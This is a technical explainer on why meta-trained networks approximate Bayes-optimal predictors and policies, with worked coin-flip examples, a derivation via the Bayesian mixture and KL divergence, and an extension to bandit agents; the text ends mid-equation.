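# Meta-learning as approximate Bayesian inference: why a meta-trained network can behave like the Bayes-optimal policy

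## What are meta-training and Bayes-optimal behaviour?

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related problems so that it needs little data to solve a new one. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with mazes in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. An agent that practises in a single maze learns the way through it, but practising in a broad class of mazes teaches the agent a general method for exploring new ones.

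The method learned in this way can come very close to Bayesian inference, the procedure that probability theory prescribes for revising beliefs in the light of data. This may seem odd, because nobody writes Bayes' rule into the network and the training program only reduces a measure of error. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) describes Bayes-optimality here as the implicit solution to a numerical optimisation problem, whereas modellers usually assume it explicitly. Understanding how this could happen requires knowing what the training program does and what an ideal Bayesian would do with the same data.

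### The training loop

A *task* is one source of data, such as a coin with a particular bias or a maze with a particular layout. In this literature each coin is a separate task, although everyday speech would call "predicting coin flips" the task. A parameter $\theta$ identifies the task, and for a coin $\theta$ is the probability of heads. Each task assigns a probability $P(x_{1:N}\mid\theta)$ to every sequence of $N$ observations. The *task distribution* $P(\theta)$ describes how often each task appears in training.

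Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, break the training of a predictor into four steps, which the training program repeats until the network stops improving:

1. Reset the network's memory to a fixed starting value.
2. Draw a task $\theta$ at random from the task distribution.
3. Generate one or more sequences of observations from that task.
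4. Change the network's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers its prediction error on those sequences.

Within a sequence the network works one observation at a time. In a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from step to step, each step computes

$$(\pi_t, m_t) = f(x_{t-1}, m_{t-1}),$$

where $x_{t-1}$ is the latest observation, $m_{t-1}$ the memory so far, $m_t$ the new memory and $\pi_t$ the forecast for the next observation. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has no such running state and instead has access to the whole sequence so far, so resetting its memory means clearing that context. The function $f$ stays the same throughout a sequence.

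Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict coin flips. The training data consisted of 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each with ten flips of a different coin, so it covered 100,000 coins with only ten flips of each.

The parameter $\theta$ is not an input to the network or to the error measure, which depends only on the forecasts and the observations. Because of the reset, nothing about the previous coin carries over to the next. The network can therefore get information about the current coin only from the current sequence, and any information it uses about coins in general must be stored in its weights.

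### Slow learning in the weights, fast learning in the memory

Because of that split, the network learns in two ways, at different speeds. Its weights change slowly, over thousands of tasks, while its memory state changes with every observation, even after training ends and the weights stay fixed.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) show this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* using two-armed bandits, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown chances of paying out. They trained a recurrent network for 20,000 episodes of 100 choices each, with new payout chances in every episode. Then they set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes, and it still found the better lever. When they removed the reward from the network's inputs, performance dropped to chance, as one would expect if the network adapted using the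 data passing through its memory.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) describes the same arrangement as a "slow" learning algorithm finding a "fast" one. The network's weights encode the fast algorithm, and its activations hold that algorithm's current state. Wang and colleagues stress that the two algorithms need not resemble each other. For example, gradient descent may set the weights, while the procedure they carry out is closer to counting.

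This kind of fast adaptation, in which the network adjusts to the data in its current input without changing its weights, is called *in-context learning*. The term is best known from large language models, which can often continue a pattern after a few examples in the prompt. Genewein and colleagues also use it for a small network that has received the results of a few coin flips as input.

Some meta-learning methods adapt to each new task by changing the network's weights instead of relying on memory. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes one such method, usually called MAML, which trains the initial weights so that one or a few steps of gradient descent on a new task's data will give good performance. The designer chooses this learning rule in advance. Memory-based meta-learning leaves the rule open, so training can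 produce any way of using past experience that the architecture can express.

### A coin of unknown bias

Suppose the training program draws each coin's probability of heads uniformly between 0 and 1. This distribution is the *prior*, which describes what one can know about a coin before the first flip.

Now suppose that $t$ flips have produced $h$ heads. A coin with bias $\theta$ generates that exact sequence with probability $\theta^h(1-\theta)^{t-h}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability and rescales the result so that it adds up to one, which gives the *posterior*, the distribution over possible biases after the data:

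$$p(\theta\mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\theta^h(1-\theta)^{t-h}}{\int_0^1 u^h(1-u)^{t-h}\,du}.$$

To forecast the next flip, a Bayesian doesn't pick the most likely bias. She averages the forecasts of all possible coins, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the *posterior predictive*. The integral of $u^a(1-u)^b$ from 0 to 1 is $a!\,b!/(a+b+1)!$, so the average comes out as

$$P(\text{heads}\mid h \text{ heads in } t \text{ flips}) = \frac{(h+1)!\,(t-h)!/(t+2)!}{h!\,(t-h)!/(t+1)!} = \frac{h+1}{t+2}.$$

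This is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century while discussing the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the observed flips, then taking the fraction of heads. The forecast is 1/2 before any flip and 2/3 after a single head. Seven heads in ten flips give 8/12, or about 0.67. Seventy in a hundred give about 0.70, which is closer to the observed fraction because the two imaginary flips matter less as real ones accumulate.

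The order of the flips doesn't affect the current forecast or any later one (heads then tails is equivalent to tails then heads), so a predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. These two counts are a *sufficient statistic*, meaning they contain all the information from past flips that matters for optimal prediction.

The usual score for comparing predictors is *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the outcome that occurred. The loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses on its outcomes. For heads, heads, tails, Laplace's rule assigns probabilities 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 to the three outcomes. Their product is 1/12, so the total loss is $\ln 12$, about 2.48.

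We can also get the same 1/12 by taking the probability that each possible coin gives to the whole sequence, $\theta^2(1-\theta)$, and averaging it over the prior. This average over tasks is the *Bayesian mixture*. Conditioning the mixture on the flips so far yields exactly the adaptive forecasts above, so the mixture already includes the updating. Ortega and colleagues warn against reading it as a static compromise that would treat every coin alike.

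### Optimal for which tasks?

A predictor is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the lowest expected loss over the task distribution among all predictors that are not told the task. In symbols, it minimises

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_{x} P(x\mid\theta)\,\ell(\pi;x),$$

where $\ell(\pi;x)$ is the loss of predictor $\pi$ on sequence $x$ (for a continuous parameter such as a coin's bias, an integral replaces the outer sum). For an agent that acts and collects rewards, the corresponding standard is the highest expected return.

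Both averages in the formula matter. On the sequence heads, heads, tails, a predictor that always says 1/2 has a loss of $\ln 8$, about 2.08, which is lower than the loss of Laplace's rule. It also has a lower expected loss on any fair coin. But averaged over coins drawn from the uniform distribution, Laplace's rule has an expected loss of about 1.94 over three flips, against 2.08 for the constant forecast. "Optimal" means only that a predictor has the lowest expected loss when averaged over both coins and flips. A predictor that knew the coin's bias would do better still, but the definition excludes predictors with that knowledge.

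Change the task distribution, and a different predictor becomes optimal. Genewein and colleagues use three coin distributions in their experiments: uniformly random biases; a single coin that lands heads with probability 0.2; and an equal mixture of two coins, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. A short calculation with Bayes' rule gives the optimal forecast of heads under each, for a run that consists of nothing but heads:

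| Task distribution | Before any flip | After 1 head | After 2 heads | After 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform biases | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| One coin, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Two coins, 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

In the bottom two rows, the task distribution limits how far the evidence can move the prediction. Ten heads in a row leave the single-coin predictor at 0.2 because its task distribution contains no other coin. The two-coin predictor quickly settles on the 0.8 coin and stays there because no other coin in its distribution fits the evidence better. Both predictors are Bayes-optimal for their own task distributions, so a claim that a network "is Bayes-optimal" is incomplete unless it specifies the task distribution.

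A Bayes-optimal agent is also neutral to risk. Because it maximises only expected return, it is indifferent between a safe option and a gamble with the same average payoff. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* adds that such an agent is neutral to ambiguity too, meaning that it acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the uncertainties involved. People are often more cautious, and the paper suggests that this caution may have advantages where safety is at stake.

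### Behaving like a Bayesian and computing like one

Calling a trained network Bayesian can mean two things. The weaker claim is that, given the same observations, the network produces the same outputs as the Bayes-optimal predictor. Ortega and colleagues write that such systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. The stronger claim is about how the network computes those outputs.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) makes the stronger claim precise using simulation, an idea from theoretical computer science. A recurrent network with fixed weights is a state machine, meaning that its current state and input determine its output and next state. The Bayes-optimal predictor is also a state machine, and for the coin its states are the pairs of counts. One machine *simulates* another if every state of the second can be matched to a state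 of the first so that, given the same input, matched states produce the same output and lead to matched next states. If each machine simulates the other, the two are computationally equivalent.

The coin example shows why this test is more demanding. A lookup table that stores every possible history of up to ten flips, along with the forecast from Laplace's rule for each, behaves in a perfectly Bayesian way within those ten flips. The counting machine can simulate the table, because every history translates into a pair of counts. But the table can't simulate the counting machine, because it has separate states for heads-tails and tails-heads where the counting machine has only one, and no single table entry corresponds to that shared state.

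Training pushes directly only on outputs. Ortega and colleagues note that the objective doesn't force a network to find the smallest adequate set of states, and that training runs from different random starting points can end in different machines. So matching forecasts leave the internal question open, and Mikulik and colleagues had to examine the states separately. (They report that, on simple tasks with known solutions, each machine could approximately simulate the other.)

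### Where the idea came from

The Bayesian interpretation of learning to learn is older than the networks that made it practical. Jonathan Baxter developed it in the 1990s, though his papers from that period went online much later. The bibliography of *Learning Model Bias* (2019) lists his Bayesian model as a 1995 manuscript. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) treats the prior as objective, meaning that it is the actual distribution of tasks in the learner's environment. Sampling from this prior means encountering a new task.

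Baxter uses face recognition as an example. A learner that knew the true distribution of face-recognition problems could rule out almost every other person's face after one picture of the right person, whereas a learner with a vague prior over network weights might need thousands of examples. Baxter's learner doesn't know the true prior, but it has a set of candidate priors and a distribution over them, the *hyper-prior*. It updates this distribution by Bayes' rule as it samples more tasks, and under suitable conditions the distribution concentrates on the true prior.

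This is still explicit inference, because someone has to write down the candidate priors and the learner has to calculate with them. It is also narrower in scope. Baxter says in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020), the online version of a 1998 book chapter, that his models provide little insight into reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the rewards of its own actions.

The memory-based approach developed separately. Wang and colleagues credit it to Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, who in 2001 trained recurrent networks on families of related functions, giving them at each step the correct answer to the previous one. The trained networks kept improving within new tasks while their weights stayed fixed. In 2016, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind and Duan and colleagues at Berkeley and OpenAI extended the method to reinforcement learning. Both groups already described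 the task distribution as a prior and compared their networks with Bayesian bandit strategies.

In 2019, Ortega and colleagues, also at DeepMind, connected the two lines of research. They argued that the training loop generates data by the process assumed in a Bayesian model, drawing first a task from the prior and then observations from that task. On this argument, the average training loss is a sampled estimate of the quantity that the Bayes-optimal strategy minimises.

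## Why does minimising prediction error over many tasks lead to Bayesian predictions?

The proof rearranges a sum, applies one inequality about logarithms, and then replaces an average over all possible sequences with an average over sampled ones. Bayes' rule appears only when we work out which forecasts the best distribution over whole sequences implies, so the proof doesn't assume it.

### Summing out the hidden task

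A predictor that forecasts one observation at a time also gives a probability to every whole sequence, as Laplace's rule gave 1/12 to heads, heads, tails. For any predictor $\pi$,

$$\pi(x_{1:N}) = \prod_{t=1}^{N}\pi(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all observations before step $t$. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the total log loss on a sequence is $-\log\pi(x_{1:N})$. Conversely, any probability distribution over sequences determines a forecast after each possible history. Choosing a predictor therefore means choosing a distribution over sequences, and we can ask which distribution has the lowest expected loss.

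Writing $x$ for a whole sequence, the expected log loss over tasks and sequences is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_x P(x\mid\theta)\,\bigl[-\log\pi(x)\bigr].$$

The bracket doesn't contain $\theta$, because the predictor never receives the task as an input. We can therefore swap the two sums and collect everything that depends on the task:

$$L(\pi) = -\sum_x\Bigl(\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)\Bigr)\log\pi(x) = -\sum_x \xi(x)\log\pi(x).$$

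The inner sum is the Bayesian mixture from the previous section, now written $\xi$. The hidden task no longer appears in the formula, so the loss is the same whether the sequences come from many unlabelled tasks or from a single source with distribution $\xi$. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) describes the training data in meta-learning as implicitly generated by a Bayesian mixture.

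The swap depends on the predictor not receiving $\theta$ as an input. If it did, the bracket would contain $\pi(x\mid\theta)$, and the loss would split into a separate problem for each task. The best answer would then be each task's own distribution, and the predictor would not need to infer the task.

### Why the mixture is the only optimum

The quantity $-\sum_x\xi(x)\log\pi(x)$ is the *cross-entropy* between the mixture and the predictor. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x\xi(x)\log\xi(x)$ splits it into two parts:

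$$L(\pi) = \underbrace{-\sum_x\xi(x)\log\xi(x)}_{H(\xi)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_x\xi(x)\log\frac{\xi(x)}{\pi(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)}.$$

The *entropy* $H(\xi)$ depends only on the tasks and how often they occur, so the choice of predictor doesn't change it. The *KL divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$ is the expected extra loss from predicting with $\pi$ when the sequences come from $\xi$.

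Gibbs' inequality states that the KL divergence is never negative, and that it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It follows from the fact that $\ln u\le u-1$ for every positive $u$, with equality only at $u=1$. Setting $u=\pi(x)/\xi(x)$ and summing over the sequences that can occur gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{x:\,\xi(x)>0}\xi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\xi(x)} \;\le\; \sum_{x:\,\xi(x)>0}\bigl(\pi(x)-\xi(x)\bigr) \;\le\; 0.$$

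The last step holds because the $\xi(x)$ add up to one and the $\pi(x)$ to at most one. If the predictor gives zero probability to a sequence that can occur, its expected loss is infinite, so it can't be optimal. Equality requires $\pi(x)=\xi(x)$ for every sequence that can occur. The Bayesian mixture therefore has a lower expected log loss than every other distribution over sequences.

For continuous observations, integrals replace the sums, and uniqueness holds except on a set of sequences with total probability zero.

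### Where Bayes' rule comes in

The optimal forecast after a history $x_{<t}$ is the mixture's probability for the extended sequence divided by its probability for the history:

$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta')}.$$

We can pull the denominator inside the upper sum. The factor in front of each task's forecast is then

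$$\frac{P(\theta)\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,P(x_{<t}\mid\theta')} = P(\theta\mid x_{<t}),$$

which is the posterior probability of the task according to Bayes' rule. The optimal forecast is therefore

$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}),$$

the posterior predictive. The only assumption about the predictor was that it should have a low expected loss.

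The KL divergence also breaks down step by step, because the logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_{t=1}^{N}\sum_{x_{<t}}\xi(x_{<t})\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(\xi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

Each history contributes a term, weighted by how often it occurs. No term can be negative, so a good forecast at one step can't offset a poor one at another, and the total is zero only if the predictor matches the posterior predictive after every history that can occur.

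The argument also applies to data with no natural order. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021) apply it to small datasets of labelled examples. They repeatedly draw a task, generate a dataset from it, hide a label and train a transformer to predict that label from the remaining examples. They call the trained network a *prior-data fitted network*, or PFN. They prove that its expected loss equals the average cross-entropy between the posterior predictive distribution and the network's output. By the same inequality, this loss is lowest when the two distributions match.

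Maeda, Nakanishi and Koyama (2020), in *Meta Learning as Bayes Risk Minimization*, reach the same optimum from a seemingly different goal, which is to find the forecast closest, on average, to the true task's own distribution, as measured by KL divergence. This goal differs from expected log loss only by the randomness within each task, which no predictor can affect (a fair coin is unpredictable even to someone who knows it is fair). They credit the solution to a 1975 result by the statistician John Aitchison. Meta-learning adds a practical way to reach this optimum when nobody can write it down.

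### Replacing the sum with samples

For ten coin flips there are 1,024 possible sequences, so a computer could evaluate the expected loss exactly. For 100 flips there are about $10^{30}$. The training program therefore uses a *Monte-Carlo estimate*, which replaces an average over everything with an average over random samples. With $K$ sequences $x^{(1)},\dots,x^{(K)}$, each from a newly drawn task, it computes

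$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}-\log\pi(x^{(k)}).$$

As $K$ grows, this average approaches $L(\pi)$ for any fixed predictor with finite expected loss.

The sampled formula contains the sequences but not the tasks that produced them. If we draw a pair $(\theta,x)$ and discard $\theta$, the remaining sequence has distribution $\xi$, so the program performs the sum over tasks by discarding the task. Ortega and colleagues call this Monte-Carlo marginalisation and note that the exact sum is intractable except in special cases.

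The expected loss is the sum of the entropy $H(\xi)$ and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\xi\,\|\,\pi)$. The entropy doesn't depend on the weights, so the loss and the divergence have the same gradient. Each batch of fresh samples gives a noisy but unbiased estimate of this gradient. The training program therefore pushes the network towards the Bayesian mixture on average, although it never calculates the mixture or any posterior.

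A PFN therefore requires only a program that can generate tasks and data, which is much less than standard approximations require. Müller and colleagues compare PFNs with two of these approximations. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* draws samples from the posterior and requires a formula proportional to it. *Variational inference* fits a simpler distribution to the posterior and requires the joint probability density of task and data. A PFN also works when these formulas are unavailable or take a lot of computation to evaluate.

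The program does the heavy computation during training, using a large number of simulated sequences, and afterwards the network produces each forecast in a single pass. This is called *amortised inference*.

### Counting sequences from two coins

A count of sequences shows how the posterior gets into the samples. Take the two equally common coins from the previous section, with a 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of heads, and suppose that the program generates 1,000 sequences. The expected numbers are:

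| Sequence so far | From the 0.8 coin | From the 0.2 coin | Share from the 0.8 coin | Share continuing with heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flips | 500 | 500 | 50% | 50% |
| Heads | 400 | 100 | 80% | 68% |
| Heads, heads | 320 | 20 | 94.1% | 76.5% |
| Heads, heads, heads | 256 | 4 | 98.5% | 79.1% |

Of the 500 sequences that begin with heads, 400 come from the 0.8 coin, because that coin is four times as likely to land heads. A second head follows in 320 of those 400 and in 20 of the other 100, for a total of 340 out of 500, or 68%. The posterior predictive gives the same number: $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$. Of the 340 sequences that begin with two heads, 260, or 76.5%, continue with a third.

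In general, the expected number of sequences that come from task $\theta$ and begin with $x_{<t}$ is proportional to $P(\theta)P(x_{<t}\mid\theta)$, the numerator of Bayes' rule. Dividing by the number of all sequences with that beginning supplies the denominator, so tasks occur among these sequences in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Ortega and colleagues describe the samples as "implicitly filtered according to Bayes rule". Less plausible tasks produce fewer sequences with a given beginning, so they carry less weight in that group.

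A network that has seen one head receives the same input in all 500 cases and must give the same forecast in all of them. If it forecasts heads with probability $q$, its average loss on the next flip is

$$-0.68\ln q-0.32\ln(1-q).$$

The average loss is lowest at $q=0.68$, where it equals 0.627. It would be 0.667 for a network that assumed the more likely coin and predicted 0.8, and 0.693 for one that ignored the head and stayed at 0.5. A network therefore minimises its average loss by weighting the two coins' probabilities of heads by the posterior probability of each coin.

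A predictor without memory can't separate the groups. Half of all 1,000 sequences have heads at any given position, so it predicts a 50% chance of heads however many have already come up. The table below compares its expected log loss with that of the Bayesian mixture and of an informed predictor that is told which coin is being flipped.

| Expected log loss | No memory | Bayesian mixture | Knows the coin |
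|---|---|---|---|
| First flip | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Second flip | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.500 |
| Third flip | 0.693 | 0.593 | 0.500 |
| Total | 2.079 | 1.913 | 1.501 |

The mixture starts level with the memoryless predictor and moves towards the informed one. Its total loss can't exceed the informed predictor's by much, however long the sequence runs. The reason is that the mixture contains the true task $\theta^*$ with weight $P(\theta^*)$, so $\xi(x)\ge P(\theta^*)P(x\mid\theta^*)$. Taking logarithms gives

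$$-\log\xi(x)+\log P(x\mid\theta^*)\;\le\;-\log P(\theta^*).$$

The left side is the *regret*, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true task. For two equally likely coins, it is at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.693, on any sequence. Ortega and colleagues use the averaged version, in which the extra loss per observation shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$.

This bound is not useful when the prior is continuous, as with uniformly random biases, because each individual bias then has zero probability. For such cases, Maeda and colleagues cite a large-sample result. Under standard regularity conditions, the optimal forecast's expected KL divergence from the true task's distribution after $n$ observations is about $d/2n$, where $d$ is the number of hidden parameters. For a coin with one unknown bias, these divergences add up to a total regret of roughly $\tfrac12\ln n$, which keeps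 growing, but very slowly.

### Rare histories

Among 500 sampled sequences that begin with heads, the share whose second flip is also heads typically differs from the expected 68% by about two percentage points. That is accurate enough for the network to learn a good forecast, but most longer histories are much rarer. Ten flips that strictly alternate, starting with heads, have a probability of $0.16^5$ under the two-coin mixture, or about one in 9,500, so a sample of 1,000 sequences will usually not include that history.

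A lookup table with a separate entry for each history would therefore need an enormous sample. A network can do better by treating related histories alike. For example, the 252 orderings of five heads and five tails should all get the same forecast, and together they make up 2.6% of all ten-flip sequences. A network that stores only the two counts can learn from all of them at once.

Ortega and colleagues similarly note that symmetries of this kind make learning easier by reducing the number of distinct situations for which the network must find a forecast. Without any such symmetry, that number grows exponentially with the length of the sequences. The proof guarantees that Bayesian predictions minimise the expected error in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee that they are easy to learn.

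### What other losses produce

Grouping sequences by their shared past gives the same posterior mixture of continuations whether the designer chooses log loss or another loss. After each history, the network's best output is the one with the lowest expected loss on that mixture.

Squared error is the most common alternative. If the network outputs a number $a$ and the next value is $y$, the expected squared error after a history splits into

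$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-a)^2\mid x_{<t}\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}(y\mid x_{<t}) + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x_{<t}]-a\bigr)^2.$$

Only the second term depends on $a$, and it is zero when $a$ is the mean of the posterior predictive. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) applies this to networks that learn functions from examples. For these networks, the optimal output is the posterior mean of the function's value at the new input, and the paper's "Bayes gap" measures how well a trained network approximates it.

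If we code heads as 1 and tails as 0, the mean is the probability of heads. Squared error is minimised by the mean, so it also leads to a forecast of 0.68 after one head. Absolute error leads to a forecast of 1, because it is minimised by the median and most continuations are heads. Each of these forecasts is Bayes-optimal for its own loss.

However, squared error and log loss don't preserve the same information. Suppose the next value will be either −1 or +1 with equal probability. Minimising squared error gives an output of 0, a value that never occurs, whereas minimising log loss gives a forecast that puts half of the probability on each value. Log loss is therefore the natural choice if the network needs to express uncertainty.

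For continuous values, log loss requires an output format that can represent a density. Müller and colleagues divide the range of possible values into intervals and have the network assign a probability to each. They prove that with enough intervals, the resulting histogram can approximate a broad class of densities to any precision. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (2026) shows that, for a fixed set of intervals, minimising the expected log loss reduces to minimising a cross-entropy over the interval probabilities. The best output therefore gives each interval its probability under the true conditional distribution, restricted to the range that the intervals cover.

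### Everything in the input counts as evidence

The derivation shows that the target is exactly the distribution of the next outcome given everything the network receives. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) says that much of the literature on PFNs overlooked a consequence of this.

A PFN receives a set of labelled examples, called the context, and the features of a new case, called the query. The query's features may also contain information about the task, although a PFN is usually described as computing a posterior over tasks from the context alone and then applying it to the query.

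Kobialka and colleagues illustrate this with points that belong to one of two classes. In each task, the points of each class scatter around a centre whose position is unknown. Suppose the context contains many points of class 0 and only a few of class 1, so that the centre of class 0 is well known and that of class 1 is not. A query far from both groups would be a very unusual member of class 0, but it could easily belong to class 1, whose centre may lie closer to the query than the few known points suggest. The optimal forecast therefore leans towards class 1, partly because of where the query lies, an effect that a forecast based on beliefs from the context alone would miss.

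They then tested which of the two forecasts a network learns by training a transformer on a family of tasks small enough to calculate both exactly, with two labelled examples in each context. With standard training, the network learned the forecast that also draws on the query. When they changed the training data so that each query's label came from a new task, drawn with probabilities that depended only on the context, the network learned the other forecast. In both cases, it approximated the optimal forecast for its training data.

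The result supports the derivation, since a small change in how the data were generated changed the network's behaviour in the predicted way. It also shows that comparing a network with "the" Bayesian answer is fair only if that answer is conditioned on exactly the same inputs. The two forecasts are the same if the distribution of features is independent of the rule that assigns labels. Kobialka and colleagues show that this independence fails for commonly used priors.

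### The conditions

Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for Bayes-optimal behaviour in their 2023 paper, realizability and convergence. The derivation also relies on three features of the training setup:

- *Realizability* means that some setting of the network's weights represents the Bayes-optimal solution. If no setting does, training can at best reach the representable distribution with the lowest KL divergence from the mixture. For the memoryless predictor of two coins, this is the constant forecast of 1/2. (A later section returns to why memory is necessary.)
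- *Convergence* means that training actually reaches such a setting. Gibbs' inequality guarantees a single optimum among distributions over sequences, but gradient descent moves through the space of weights, where it may stall or settle elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues call it "a very strong assumption" that training finds the minimiser.
- The program must draw enough samples. With a small, fixed set of sequences, a flexible network can lower the sampled loss by memorising them, and the sampled loss then no longer tracks the expected loss.
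- The network must start each task from the same initial state. Memory left over from an earlier sequence would act as an additional input. If both sequences came from the same coin, it would contain real evidence about that coin, and if they came from independently drawn coins, the network would have to learn to ignore it.
- The network must not receive the identity of the task, either directly or through a clue that will be missing later. If the program always trained on the two coins in strict alternation and told the network the number of the current sequence, the network could work out the coin without looking at the flips.

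The condition that training samples enough tasks interacts with the other conditions. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (2026) states that, for squared error, the learned function approaches the conditional mean as the number of sampled tasks goes to infinity, provided the class of functions is rich enough and training finds a global optimum. This limit doesn't specify how many tasks are enough, and a richer class of functions helps with realizability but also makes memorisation easier.

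Under these conditions, Bayes-optimality is a matter of degree. Since the entropy term is constant, any reduction in expected log loss is an equal reduction in KL divergence from the mixture, even if the divergence never reaches zero. This gives some support to a claim by Genewein and colleagues in their 2025 paper that models come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The claim holds if "improve" means a lower expected loss on the original task distribution, but a network that improves by some other standard need not come closer to the ideal.

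### Histories that training never tests

Even when all the conditions hold, the result constrains a network's forecasts only after histories that have positive probability under the mixture. Suppose one coin always lands heads and the other always lands tails. Heads followed by tails then never occurs, so no forecast made after that sequence counts towards the loss, and the network can output anything there. Bayes' rule gives no answer either, because it would require dividing zero by zero. Müller and colleagues therefore limit their theorem to inputs for which the posterior predictive is defined.

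The result also does not cover histories longer than the training sequences, although such histories may be possible. The loss includes forecasts only up to the last training step. Beyond that, as Ortega and colleagues note, accuracy depends on how the network happens to generalise.

More training can't always close this gap. In a second task distribution, 18% of coins always land heads, 18% always land tails, and 64% are fair. This distribution assigns a probability of 0.26 to three heads, 0.26 to three tails, and 0.08 to each of the other six sequences of three flips. The pair of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8 yields the same eight probabilities. A network trained on sequences of three flips therefore has the same optimal forecasts under either distribution, and which of the two produced its training data can't be determined from that data. But the correct forecasts for a fourth flip differ: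 after three heads, the probability of another head is 79% under the two-coin distribution and 85% under the second one.

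## Does the argument carry over from predicting to acting?

The argument carries over in part. A network that chooses actions can learn to use Bayesian posteriors much as a predictor does, but its actions affect which data it receives. The optimal solution also depends on the training goal, and in 2019 Ortega and colleagues gave constructions for two such goals. Training a network to imitate experts who know the task produces a *Thompson sampler*, which acts on a guess about the task drawn from the posterior. Training it to maximise reward produces the Bayes-optimal policy, which gives up some reward now if the information gained is worth more later.

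### How actions change the training data

A *policy* $\pi$ gives a probability to each action $a_t$ after a history $h_t$ of earlier actions and observations. During training the program draws a task, the network acts and the task responds. A run of $T$ steps therefore has probability

$$P^\pi(a_{1:T},o_{1:T}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(o_t\mid\theta,h_t,a_t).$$

The network doesn't receive $\theta$, so $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ is the same for every task. It cancels when we work out how often each task lies behind a given history:

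$$P(\theta\mid h_{t+1}) \propto P(\theta)\prod_{s\le t}P(o_s\mid\theta,h_s,a_s).$$

Sampling filters the tasks by Bayes' rule, as it did for the predictor. Only the task's responses are evidence about the task. The network's choice of action determines what it can learn from a response, but is not itself evidence.

Two other things do change. First, the predictor learned from a fixed distribution over sequences, whereas changing the acting network's weights also changes how often each history occurs. For example, a network that never pulls a lever gets no data about it. Second, a record of coin flips includes the next flip, which is the right answer for the predictor, but a record of lever pulls doesn't show which lever would have been best.

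### Imitating experts who know the task

One way to supply the right answer is to ask an expert. In this construction, the program has a policy for each task that performs well when the task is known. At each step it compares the network's policy with the expert's and computes the loss

$$\ell_t = -\sum_a P(a\mid\theta,h_t)\log\pi(a\mid h_t).$$

The network then carries out an action drawn from its own policy. The expert's answer affects only the loss.

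This is the prediction problem again, with the expert's action in place of the next observation. The best output is therefore the posterior average of the experts' policies:

$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h_t)\,P(a\mid\theta,h_t).$$

If each expert always picks the best lever for its task, this formula gives the posterior probability that lever $a$ is best. An agent can produce the same behaviour by drawing one task from the posterior and acting as if that task were true. This is Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 paper by William Thompson.

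A Thompson sampler explores because it is uncertain about which action is best, not because it calculates what it would gain from finding out. Suppose we add a lever that gives no reward but reveals the success rates of all the others. In a long enough run, pulling it once would increase later rewards by more than the one reward given up. But an expert who already knows the success rates would never pull this lever, so a perfect imitator gives it zero probability too. As Ortega and colleagues put it, Thompson samplers are optimal in the sense of log loss but not in the Bayes-optimal sense.

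### Maximising return

The other construction needs no experts, only a reward $r(a,o)$ for each action and response. Let the *belief* $b$ be the current posterior over tasks, and let $V_k(b)$ be the highest expected return with $k$ steps left. For bandits, where nothing except the belief carries over from one step to the next,

$$V_k(b)=\max_a\sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\bigl[r(a,o)+V_{k-1}(b_{ao})\bigr],\qquad V_0=0,$$

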